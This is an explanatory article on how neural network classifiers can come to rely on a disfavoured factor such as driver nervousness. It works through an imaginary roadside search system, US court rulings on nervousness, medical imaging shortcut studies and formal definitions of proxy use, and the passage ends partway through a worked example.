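# Hidden reliance on a disfavoured factor in neural network classifiers, and the audits that can reveal it

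## A roadside search system and the factor it should hardly count

A classifier is a computer model that assigns cases to categories, such as loan applications to "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. A network can predict well and still depend in part on a disfavoured factor, meaning a consideration that the law forbids or allows to carry only little weight in the decision. Its operators may not know this, so their stated rationale, the reasons they give for its decisions, may omit the factor in good faith. Auditors try to find out from the model and its behaviour whether it depends on such a factor.

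Suppose a highway police force buys a system that flags drivers for a search. Cameras and a microphone record each traffic stop. A neural network receives the video of the people in the car, the sound of their conversation with the officer, and details of the trip, such as the car's origin and destination and when the rental company expects it back. The network estimates the chance that the car carries drugs, and the system flags the driver if the estimate is above some threshold. The operators say that it considers implausible travel plans and the circumstances of the trip. The estimate also rises when the driver seems nervous, but the operators' explanation does not mention nervousness, and US courts give it little weight.

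The system is imaginary and resembles the Contraband Detector from a legal thought experiment, but researchers have pursued a similar aim. In *Coding Suspicion*, Crivella, Oliver and Gray (2018) proposed a model of drug stops that would predict both how judges rule and the odds of finding drugs.

### How a classifier learns

A neural network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic. Everything reaches it as numbers: the brightness of each dot in a video frame, the air pressure at each instant of a recording, the hours left on a rental agreement. A unit in the first layer multiplies each input x by a number of its own, a weight w, and adds up the products and a constant b. It passes on the result if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

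h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Many such units form a layer, and their results are the inputs to the next layer. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then converts the final total s into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the estimated probability of drugs.

The weights start out random, so the first estimates are useless. Training improves them using recordings of past stops, each labelled with whether officers found drugs. For an estimate p, the training program computes a penalty of −log p if the car held drugs and −log(1 − p) if it did not. If the car held drugs, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an estimate of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The program then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. The procedure does not distinguish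 between factors a judge would accept and those a judge would reject. If trembling hands were correlated with drugs in the recordings, the weights can shift so that trembling hands raise the estimate.

A large network can memorise its training cases, so engineers test it on held-out cases, which they kept out of training. Accuracy, the share of these that it classifies correctly, can be misleading. If five cars in a hundred carry drugs, a system that never flags any car is 95% accurate. Researchers therefore often report the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) trained a model on about 800,000 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2010, to predict whether a frisk would turn up a weapon. The model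 used 33 inputs available before the frisk, including the time, the place and the officer's recorded reason for the stop, and reached an AUC of 79% on held-out cases. It combines many small decision trees and is not a neural network, but AUC means the same thing for both.

Accuracy and AUC compare a model's outputs with known answers. Two networks can correctly classify the same held-out cases while one depends on the itinerary and the other on the driver's voice.

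Looking at the weights does not settle which is which. A network that handles video typically has millions of weights, and most of them multiply the outputs of other units. Nobody named those outputs, and training had no particular reason to make them match ideas such as "evasive" or "far from home". An engineer can even swap two units in a layer, along with all their connections, which rearranges the weights but leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. Researchers can recover some of what a network computes internally, but they need experiments to do it.

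### How courts weigh nervousness

Police in the United States who stop a car for speeding may hold it only as long as it takes to handle the ticket. To keep the driver waiting for a drug-sniffing dog, they need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that the officer can state and that point objectively to a crime. Searching the car requires probable cause, a higher standard that the dog's alert often meets. Judges must weigh the facts together rather than dismiss them one at a time, and a fact can count even if it has an innocent explanation.

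*United States v. Jordan* (2024), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, shows how a court weighs nervousness in that sum. Trooper Jeremy Burgett stopped Damara Sanders on an Ohio interstate for driving at 91 miles an hour, with Terrence Jordan beside her. Their rental car came from near Tampa, Florida, and was due back there the next morning, but Sanders had driven through the night and was still heading north to Erie, Pennsylvania, seventeen hours' drive from Tampa. She said she would extend the rental but did not know when she would return the car. Jordan was breathing heavily. Burgett called for a dog, the dog alerted, and officers found two pistols and 650 pills of a fentanyl mixture.

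Judge Thapar, for the majority, held that Burgett had enough to justify the wait. He relied on five facts: the three-day rental from Florida, the approaching return date, the overnight drive, the implausible explanations and the heavy breathing. Quoting an earlier case, he called dubious travel plans "a weighty factor". He considered nervousness alone a weak basis for suspicion, since the prospect of a ticket or a higher insurance premium makes innocent drivers nervous too. It could still contribute alongside other facts, and he thought a passenger's nervousness was stronger evidence than a driver's, because passengers usually have no dealings with the officer.

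Judge Gilman dissented. He pointed out that earlier panels of the same court had called nervousness unreliable, and that one had given it no weight without additional evidence of wrongdoing. In *United States v. Richardson*, the court found no reasonable suspicion even though one occupant's hand trembled, another's lip quivered, a third spilled the contents of her purse, and the government alleged conflicting travel stories. Gilman also rejected the point about passengers. He wrote that a Black passenger has good reason, unrelated to drugs, to breathe heavily when a white officer stops the car.

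The two judges also disagreed about whose reasons count. Thapar considered Burgett's private view of the travel plans irrelevant, because the test is what a reasonable officer would make of them. Gilman replied that a court may not later justify suspicion with a factor the officer did not actually rely on, and Burgett had never mentioned the drug-courier profile on which much of the majority's argument depended.

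Nervousness did count in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Smart* (2024), though again only a little. Trooper Shane Tilford stopped Trezith Smart for speeding in Louisiana in 2017, deployed his dog and found 5.6 kilograms of cocaine. Judge Richardson repeated the usual warning that almost everyone is nervous with the police, but explained that nervousness becomes relevant if it is extreme and the officer can give specific facts that show it. Tilford cited long pauses before answers, a stare through the windshield and a "very clunky" conversation. These facts met the test and lent "some limited support". The rest of the support came from inconsistent travel plans and a gas can inside the car.

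Judge Wynn, in dissent, saw only ordinary nervousness and noted that Smart looked calm on the dashboard video by the time Tilford decided to use the dog. He also doubted that the travel plans were suspicious. Smart had first named Biloxi, Mississippi, as his destination and then his home in North Carolina, but Biloxi is on the way.

In *Smart*, Judge Traxler, who agreed with the majority, defended the travel-plan factor partly by pointing to how Smart answered, with pauses and staring. The description of Smart as "extremely nervous" rested on the same observations. The same behaviour therefore supported both travel plans, which courts often treat as a substantial factor, and nervousness, which they treat as a weak one. A network that receives the sound of the conversation receives the same mixture, so operators who said that it weighs travel plans would not be plainly wrong.

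In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit held that arguable inconsistencies between a driver's and a passenger's accounts of their trip do not alone amount to reasonable suspicion, according to the federal defenders' summary, *Tenth Circuit Vacates Conviction*. Troopers had prolonged a stop over such inconsistencies, and the court reversed even though officers had found 100 pounds of methamphetamine. In a similar case, a Virginia trooper working from a checklist of suspicious signs found 17 kilos of cocaine, but the driver won suppression of the evidence, according to Techdirt's *Successful Evidence Suppression Motion Shows Cops Think Pretty Much Everything Is 'Suspicious'* (2023). Finding drugs did not make the officers' grounds lawful in either case. Similarly, a classifier's high accuracy does not resolve an objection to what it relies on.

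Massachusetts courts have gone furthest in asking why people are nervous. In *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered a motion to suppress evidence in a firearms case. It told judges weighing a suspect's flight to consider, where appropriate, a report's findings about Black men and the Boston police, as WBUR's *Mass. High Court* (2016) reported. An innocent Black man might run because he fears racial profiling, so his running is weaker evidence of guilt. Flight remained a factor, as Scudieri notes in *Fleeing While Black* (2021), but the court gave it less weight. Four years later, in *Commonwealth v. Evelyn*, the court extended the reasoning to "other types of nervous or evasive behavior". Judges must discount such behaviour significantly, according to the Boston Bar Association's *Massachusetts Appellate Courts Must Do More to Protect Young Black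 People*, because people will remember the long history of race-based policing for the foreseeable future.

The *California Law Review* article *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* argues that Massachusetts has since backslid on this rule. According to the article, as courts grew sceptical of "nervousness" and "furtive movements", police began using newer terms in their testimony, such as "blading" (turning the body in certain ways), and judges deferred to those instead.

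### Forbidden, weak and conditional factors

Nervousness is one of three kinds of disfavoured factor. The law forbids some factors outright. Race as the reason for a traffic stop is the standard example, although *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* points out that the Supreme Court has let police count apparent Mexican ancestry towards suspicion that someone in a car is undocumented. CommonWealth Beacon's *Grappling with driving while black, SJC offers help* reported that, on the same day it decided *Evelyn*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court made it easier for defendants to prove racial profiling in traffic stops. In a later case before the same court (2023), a defendant offered statistics to show that two of the officers involved were more likely to stop Black people than others. Officers also may not treat a driver's refusal to consent to a search as a sign of drugs.

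Other factors, such as nervousness, are lawful to consider but usually too weak to justify a detention alone. Nervousness may add some weight to a case that already has other support, and more if it is extreme.

A last group of factors counts only if someone explains why they are suspicious. Carrying a gas can, as in *Smart*, looks innocent, but Judge Richardson gave it weight because Tilford had testified that traffickers bring fuel to avoid stopping at gas stations, and because most people on a long trip do not want the fumes.

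For each factor, an auditor asks how far the system's decisions depend on what its inputs reveal about that factor. The law allows no dependence on race, as much on the gas can as the evidence about traffickers supports, and a little on nervousness, but not enough to flag a driver whose trip is otherwise unremarkable. No court has put a number on "a little". Crivella and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty when they wrote that their technology would require legislatures or judges to start deciding what numerical threshold of suspicion justifies a search.

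The kinds can also overlap. If Black drivers are more often nervous around the police, for the reasons the Massachusetts court gave, a system that depends on nervousness will tend to flag innocent Black drivers more often than innocent white ones, even without receiving their race.

### Listed factors and raw recordings

One way to study suspicion by computer is to list the factors first. Morgan Gray, Wesley Oliver, Jaromir Savelka and Kevin Ashley, lawyers and computer scientists in Pittsburgh, have done this with court opinions on drug stops. They hope to learn how much weight courts give each factor, and to use this to help judges and police assess a stop. Oliver, Gray and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computationally Assessing Suspicion* that officers' own assessments are often wrong, which leads to innocent people being needlessly detained and to courts suppressing drugs as evidence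 against guilty ones. They add that a predictive model might reveal implicit biases in judges' decisions.

Gray, Oliver and Crivella described the early version in *Identifying the Factors of Suspicion* (2020). They labelled 658 sentences from 156 opinions using fourteen categories, twelve for kinds of suspicion and two for the court's conclusion. Nervousness was a single category. The best of three simple models put 56% of sentences in the right category.

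Two years later Gray, Savelka and colleagues, in *Toward Automatically Identifying Legally Relevant Factors* (2022), worked with 211 opinions and nineteen factors. Six law students and a recent graduate marked the sentences in which a court described a factor as present. This took judgement, and the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The list now split nervousness into "physical appearance of nervousness" and "nervous behavior", and had separate entries for suspicious or inconsistent answers and for unusual travel plans. The researchers then trained a language model to find the factors in sentences it had not seen. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true instances it found, and runs from 0 to 1. Judges describe nervousness in much the same words from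 case to case, and the model scored 0.90 on the appearance of nervousness and 0.81 on nervous behaviour, compared with 0.72 on unusual travel plans.

Courts found reasonable suspicion in 63% of these opinions. Refused consent, which officers may not use as a factor, appeared often in the opinions that found suspicion and rarely in the others. This may be partly because most of the opinions found suspicion. A model trained to predict rulings could learn to use refused consent as a signal, and doing so might well improve its accuracy.

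By 2024 the group could hand much of the labelling to language models, and in *Empirical legal analysis simplified* (2024), Gray, Savelka and colleagues reported that automatic coding can improve predictions of how a case comes out. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors* (2024), they also had language models propose the factors. They used 174 opinions, in 71% of which the court found suspicion, and scored predictions of the ruling on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Factors that experts had listed and marked scored 0.56 with one prediction method and 0.66 with another. Factors that a language model proposed and a person then tidied up scored between 0.30 and 0.56, and when language models also did the tidying, no score exceeded 0.36. Some of the proposals were legally meaningless, such as the officer's training and experience, which bears on whether to believe the officer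 and not on whether the driver is a trafficker. One of the refined factors, "Nervous Behavior and Evasive Answers", combined the weak factor with part of the one the operators favoured.

These models predict rulings, whereas the roadside system predicts the presence of drugs. The opinions also give a lopsided view of drivers, because a judge normally reviews a stop only after a search has found something illegal. They can show how courts talk about nervousness, but not how often innocent drivers are nervous, which one would need to know to tell whether nervousness predicts drugs at all.

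A written list of factors makes auditing easier, though. Each factor has its own column, with a 1 if the court described it and a 0 if not. An auditor can see that nervousness is among the inputs, check how a simple model weights it, or delete the column and retrain. The New York frisk model allows the same inspection, since its inputs include the officer's recorded reasons. An auditor can question a named factor even though the name may mean little. For example, officers cited "furtive movements" in more than half of the 4.4 million New York stops in a study that *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion* describes.

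The roadside system's input has no column for nervousness. A minute of high-definition colour video is about eleven billion numbers before compression, and the signs an officer would call nervousness are spread across the recording, in the pace of someone's breathing, the length of a pause or the direction of a glance. The pause is in the same few seconds of sound as the answer about Tampa. Operators can truthfully say that they never gave the network nervousness as an input, but the recordings may still reveal it (the proxy capacity of the inputs), and the flags may still depend on it (proxy use).

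## How a network comes to use a factor nobody gave it

The roadside recordings contain many unlabelled traces of nervousness. Each may be weak, but a network can combine them. Suppose that three cues each match a driver's nervousness 90% of the time and that their errors are independent. At least two of the three will then be right 97% of the time, so a unit that adds them together comes close to reproducing the nervousness column that the operators left out.

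If nervous drivers in the past stops carried drugs more often than calm ones, the network learns to use these traces of nervousness, because doing so lowers the penalty. Engineers then test the network on held-out stops, which usually come from the same collection of recordings and contain the same correlation, so a trace that helped in training helps again in the test. The good score gives the engineers no reason to look further.

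In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. Some shortcuts depend on a spurious signal, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Relying on nervousness only partly fits the definition of a shortcut, because nervousness might keep predicting drugs on the highway for years.

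### Two equally accurate systems

The figures in this example are invented. Of 10,000 stopped cars, 1,000 carry drugs. Nervousness appears in 60% of the carriers and 30% of the other drivers. A cue in the driver's speech, S, matches nervousness 90% of the time, which means that 90% of nervous drivers and 10% of calm ones show it. The share of each group with S is therefore:

carriers: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.58

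others: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.34

A second cue, T, comes from the trip details, and the law permits the system to use it. One example is a rental car that cannot be back by its return date. T also appears in 58% of carriers and 34% of non-carriers, and within each group it is independent of both S and nervousness.

One system flags every driver with S, and another flags every driver with T. Each flags 580 carriers and 3,060 other drivers, so the hit rate is 580 / 3,640, or 15.9%. Each also correctly passes 5,940 drivers without drugs, which makes its accuracy (580 + 5,940) / 10,000, or 65.2%. (Flagging nobody would score 90%, but would find no drugs.)

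The two systems nevertheless disagree about a great many people. They disagree about a driver who shows exactly one of the cues:

carriers: 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 × 1,000 = 487

others: 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 × 9,000 = 4,039

That is 4,526 drivers, or 45% of the total. The systems also differ in which innocent drivers they flag. Of the 9,000 drivers without drugs, 2,700 are nervous and 6,300 are calm. The S system flags 2,430 of the nervous drivers and 630 of the calm ones, so nervousness makes an innocent driver nine times as likely to be flagged. The T system flags 34% of both groups.

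No accuracy figure can distinguish these systems. Every such figure is calculated from the numbers of carriers flagged, carriers missed, innocent drivers flagged and innocent drivers passed, and those numbers are the same for each system. The AUC is also the same, at 62%. A larger test would only measure these shared figures more precisely.

A real network can use both cues, and training pushes it to do so. Among drivers with T, 24.4% of those who also show S carry drugs, compared with 10.8% of those without S. The estimates with the lowest penalty therefore depend on S, even though a lawful cue of equal strength is available. If engineers made the network ignore S, its predictions would be worse.

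### What the labels record

The example assumes that somebody looked inside all 10,000 cars. Police records show whether a car held drugs only if officers searched it, and officers may have chosen the nervous drivers. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) expresses it using X for the inputs, Y for the outcome and D for the human decision, with D = 1 for a search. The operators want P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of drugs given the inputs. Training on the searched cars estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of drugs given the inputs and an officer's decision to search. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in the courts. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person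 would have missed court or committed another crime.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that officers searched all 3,300 nervous drivers in the example and nobody else. Engineers could label the stops in several ways, and their choice would change how useful each cue appears.

| Label used for training and testing | AUC of S | AUC of T |
|---|---|---|
| True contents of every car (unknown in practice) | 62% | 62% |
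| Contents of searched cars only | 50% | 62% |
| Contents, with unsearched cars counted as clean | 79% | 61% |
| The officer's decision to search | 90% | 51% |

S has no predictive value among the searched drivers because all of them are nervous. By contrast, counting unsearched cars as clean mislabels the 400 calm carriers and makes S look much better than T, although the two are equally good at finding drugs. The held-out stops have the same wrong labels, so the error would look correct in testing. Real officers are less consistent than this, and real differences would be smaller.

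Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a related result about racial bias. In their model, officers search a pedestrian if the chance of contraband seems high enough, judging partly by behaviour that never enters the records. Biased officers accept a lower chance when the pedestrian is Black, so they search more Black pedestrians whose behaviour was unremarkable, and a smaller share of those searches find anything. An algorithm trained on the searched pedestrians then rates Black people as less risky the more biased the officers were. If it is instead trained to predict the officers' decisions, or if its makers count unsearched people as carrying no contraband, it inherits the bias. Simulations with New York stop records from 2008 to 2013 showed the same pattern.

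The reversal depends on officers acting on information that the algorithm lacks. The roadside system's network receives video of the stop, which contains much of that information, so the reversal should be weaker there. Even so, an auditor who knows only that officers distrusted nervous drivers cannot infer how the trained network treats those drivers. The auditor also needs to know which stops the engineers used and how they labelled them.

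A network trained on judges' rulings would learn which facts go with a finding of suspicion, but little about which drivers carry drugs. If judges give weight to nervousness without admitting it, the network would learn that weight too.

Some labels are poor measures of the outcome even when nobody is missing from the data. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) criticise tools that use re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending, because an arrest is not a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. A return to prison can also mislead, because courts are slow and some people go back for a crime they committed before their first sentence.

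### Many models that fit equally well

Better labels would still not determine whether the network uses S or T. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out cases. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random starting weights.

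They tested this with image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record models. For each task they trained models that differed only in such details and performed equally well on ordinary held-out data. The models' results diverged on stress tests, which check a particular behaviour, such as whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. An audit of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about a replacement trained next year, even if the data and code stay the same.

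D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best predictions on the training data require the unwanted cue. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. The roadside example contains both problems. The choice between S alone and T alone is underspecified, since the two score the same. Once the network can combine them, the conflict is structural, and retraining with new random numbers will not remove it.

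Statisticians call the models whose error is within a small margin of the best the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model would refuse and an equally accurate one would accept. Two yes-or-no models can disagree only on cases that exactly one of them gets wrong, so the S and T systems, each of which misclassifies 34.8% of drivers, could disagree on at most 69.6% of them.

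Similarly accurate models may disagree far less than the worst case allows. Singh and Castillo studied about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019 and found many similarly accurate models for predicting a return to prison. The models' predictions for individuals agreed considerably more than in the worst case. But these models were simple scoring systems with whole-number weights on 43 listed features, and networks that take video as input can differ from one another in many more ways.

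Two models can also make the same decision by relying on different inputs. One system might flag a driver because of a pause and another because of the rental agreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. Comparing the two systems' flags would not reveal the difference. Partly for this reason, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that testing should cover a model's internal workings as well as its outputs.

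### Cases from medicine

Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, where hospitals record the circumstances of each scan and researchers can test a model on patients matched for them. In an early example, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 78%. Other networks trained on the same images identified the scanner model (AUC 100%) and predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 79%). Such details help predict fractures because a doctor who suspects one may order the scan differently. A model given only the hospital's records of the process, with no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 89%, higher than the image network's.

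The researchers then built test sets in which these details could not help, by matching patients who had fractures with similar patients who did not. The image network's AUC was 77% on a random sample and 76% after matching for age and sex. It fell to 67% after matching for further patient traits such as weight and a recent fall, and to 52%, about the level of guessing, after also matching for the hospital variables. The drop implicates the patient and hospital variables as a group, but does not show that the scanner alone was responsible. Another fracture detector, by Gale and colleagues, kept its AUC of 99% under the same kind of test, although there were fewer variables to match.

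A classifier trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays can learn to detect the treatment instead, as *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explains. Patients who have already been diagnosed are usually treated with a drain, a tube that is plainly visible in the image. A model that relies on the tube would do worst on untreated patients, who need it most.

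Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tested for a less visible influence, the patient's history. They trained text models to predict what an X-ray would show from the notes of earlier hospital stays, without the image. These models reached an AUC of 71% for collapsed lung. They then paired patients who had a condition with patients who did not have it but whose notes implied the same risk. In these matched patients, an image model's AUC for collapsed lung dropped from 87.9% to 72.2%, and it dropped significantly for all 13 findings they examined. The model may have been inferring the history from the image. Wang and colleagues also suggest, and their data cannot rule out, that healthy patients with a worrying history may have X-rays that are harder to tell from diseased ones.

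Some traces are invisible to people. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022), which radiologists generally thought impossible. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 91% to 99%, including at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Body-mass index alone gave 55%, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 65%. The networks still performed well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays.

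These experiments established that the images reveal race, but not that any diagnosis depended on it. The finding may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reported that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound videos and generalised poorly to other institutions. The networks seemed to rely on other known differences between the groups to predict race. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) tested more directly whether classifiers use such attributes. It varied the imbalances of race and sex in training sets of brain scans, and found that both attributes could become shortcuts in classifiers for Alzheimer's disease.

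Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, showed that further training can strengthen a shortcut while accuracy barely changes. Sharma started with a general model of eye photographs and a simple glaucoma classifier that used its output. The general model was then trained further on a small dataset of 420 eyes, in which the healthy patients were younger than those with glaucoma. In three separate runs with different random numbers, the AUC rose only slightly, from 82.6% to between 82.7% and 83.7%. The correlation between glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so older people without the disease had become more likely to get a high score. On a larger dataset, where age and glaucoma were only weakly related, the AUC rose to 91% and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. The datasets differed in both size and age balance, so the experiment cannot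 separate their effects.

A link with age could be legitimate, since ageing and glaucoma both change the area where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Sharma therefore paired diseased and healthy eyes of similar age, so that age could no longer help the model tell them apart. Within the pairs, removing the information about age and sex from the model's features no longer reduced its accuracy. This suggests a shortcut, although there were only 79 pairs. The driver's pauses in *Smart* were similarly ambiguous.

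The closest case to the roadside recordings is a study of detecting depression from interview transcripts. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained some models on only the participant's answers and others on only the interviewer's questions. On interviews with 116 Italian speakers, one type of model scored an F1 of 0.79 from the answers and 0.98 from the questions. On held-out test interviews from two English-language collections, the same type of model did better with the questions in one collection (0.56 against 0.40) and worse in the other (0.53 against 0.68).

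In the English interviews, the models that saw only the interviewer's questions concentrated on a few of them, such as whether the participant still went to therapy. The next question depended on the answer, so the questions alone revealed part of what the participant had said. Burdisso and colleagues warned in *DAIC-WOZ* (2024) that interviewers often adapt their questions to probe for symptoms they suspect. Troopers also adapt their questions to what they suspect. One who notices trembling hands may ask about the luggage a second time, and the microphone records the question. A network trained on such recordings could pick up the trooper's impression of nervousness even if the engineers had deleted every word the driver spoke.

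## Whether the inputs reveal the factor and whether the model uses it

A chest X-ray can reveal a patient's race even if no diagnosis depends on it, and the roadside recordings can reveal nervousness even if the network doesn't use it. An auditor therefore has to measure what the inputs reveal separately from what the model uses.

### Capacity and use

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compared the meanings that earlier authors gave to "proxy" and separated them into parts. Two of these parts are proxy capacity, which is how accurately someone could recreate the factor from the proxy, and proxy use, which is the degree to which the proxy's value helps to produce the model's output.

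Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, apply the same two ideas to European law on direct discrimination. In their example, a modern network could probably predict skin colour accurately from photographs of faces, but that does not mean every face recognition system built from such photographs uses skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) describe a case small enough to check completely. A bank knows which of four zip codes each applicant lives in. Two are mostly white and two are mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white ones, it uses race through a proxy. If it lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, perhaps because both are suburbs, its decisions depend on zip code, which reveals race, but they do not depend on race.

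If the two invented search systems both receive the full recording, their inputs can reveal the same amount about nervousness, but only the system that flags on the speech cue S, not the one that flags on the trip cue T, uses that information.

The capacity of a set of inputs varies with the population, as Tschantz points out, so a proxy may work in Atlanta and fail in the rest of Georgia. It also depends on what other information the model has. The language a family speaks at home is a much better sign of immigration if the model also has the family's country of residence. A two-second pause may reveal little unless the network also has data on how quickly the same driver normally talks. The type of model matters too, because a model that can only add its inputs cannot build a proxy that requires multiplying them. So a large network might be able to predict nervousness even if an auditor's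 simple model cannot.

### Rival definitions

A model can use an input that has some capacity to reveal a factor without doing anything most people would call relying on that factor. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test. The gene is more common in some racial groups, so the test result has some capacity to reveal race, and the model uses the result. But calling the test a proxy for race seems odd, since the gene is far more directly related to the disease than race is. Researchers have tried to exclude such cases in several ways.

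Datta and colleagues look inside the program. In their definition, a program has proxy use of a factor if some part of it computes a result that is associated with the factor, and if changing that result while holding the other inputs fixed can change the output. They measure the association between the part's result X and the factor Z on a scale from 0 to 1:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

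H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. Influence is the probability that the decision about a randomly chosen person changes when the value the part computed for them is replaced with the value it computed for another randomly chosen person. In the system that flags the 36.4% of drivers who show S, the association with nervousness is 0.34 and the influence is 2 × 0.364 × 0.636, or 46%.

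A proxy must both predict the factor and be predictable from it. With enough inputs, some combination will predict almost any factor, so if the first condition were sufficient, most machine-learned models would count as using a proxy. A full recording of a traffic stop may reveal that the driver was nervous, but nobody could reconstruct the recording from that fact, so the recording as a whole is not a proxy for nervousness. A unit inside the network that is active mainly for nervous drivers could be one.

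Looking inside a model also catches disguised use of a factor. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that sorts applicants by race through their zip codes and hides this by also approving people who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline it. The approvals no longer correlate with race, but a step in the program still does, and the decision depends on that step. They also proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's input-output behaviour can meet four conditions that all seem reasonable, so they define it by the way the program is written. Their search method tries every part of a program in turn, which suits decision trees and simple formulas, but they concede that it can miss parts that have a weak influence individually and a strong one together. It may therefore miss the use of nervousness in a network that spreads traces of it over thousands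 of units.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from causes in the world. The auditor first draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A proxy is something that the factor affects, directly or through other variables, and that the auditor has chosen to label as a proxy. A model with output R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

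Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means that someone sets the proxy's value from outside, rather than just observing it, and lets the effects follow. Suppose nervousness lengthens a driver's pauses, each extra second of pause prompts the trooper to ask two more questions, and each question adds 0.1 to the network's score. An extra second of pause then raises the score by 0.2 through the questions, even if the network ignores the pauses themselves. To satisfy the equation, the network would need to subtract 0.2 for each second of pause, which it can do only if it receives the pauses as input. Deleting the pauses from the input would therefore leave the effect in place.

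This definition covers only the routes that pass through a labelled proxy, so trembling hands could still raise the score unless the auditor labelled them too. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer a stricter definition, under which every causal route from the factor to the output is objectionable unless it passes through a variable that the auditor accepts. In a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, women were admitted less often overall because they applied to more competitive departments, and one might accept the choice of department as an explanation. For nervousness, an auditor might accept contradictory answers. However, the same data can fit different causal graphs, and Kilbertus and colleagues proved that statistics of the data alone cannot, in general, settle whether an objectionable route exists. So someone has to decide whether drivers pause because they are nervous or because they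 are trying to remember when the rental is due.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, ask why the proxy is useful. Their example is a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, and the model probably uses membership for that reason. If the insurer compared only people with the same genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk. It would predict claims just as well among people of the same race, so it is probably not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers.

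The cue S fails this test. In the example, 18.2% of nervous drivers and 6.0% of calm drivers carry drugs, whether or not they show S, so S predicts drugs only through its association with nervousness. By contrast, 27.5% of nervous drivers with the trip cue T carry drugs, compared with 12.4% of those without it.

### A speech cue with an innocent explanation

Suppose now that the network has learned to flag slow speech, and that tiredness causes the slowness. In another invented set of 10,000 drivers, 2,000 have driven through the night and speak slowly, and the other 8,000 have slept and speak at a normal pace. Drug couriers often drive through the night, so 30% of the overnight drivers carry drugs, compared with 5% of the others. Lack of sleep also makes people nervous, so 80% of the overnight drivers are nervous, compared with 20% of the others. Within each group, nervous drivers are no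 more likely than calm ones to carry drugs.

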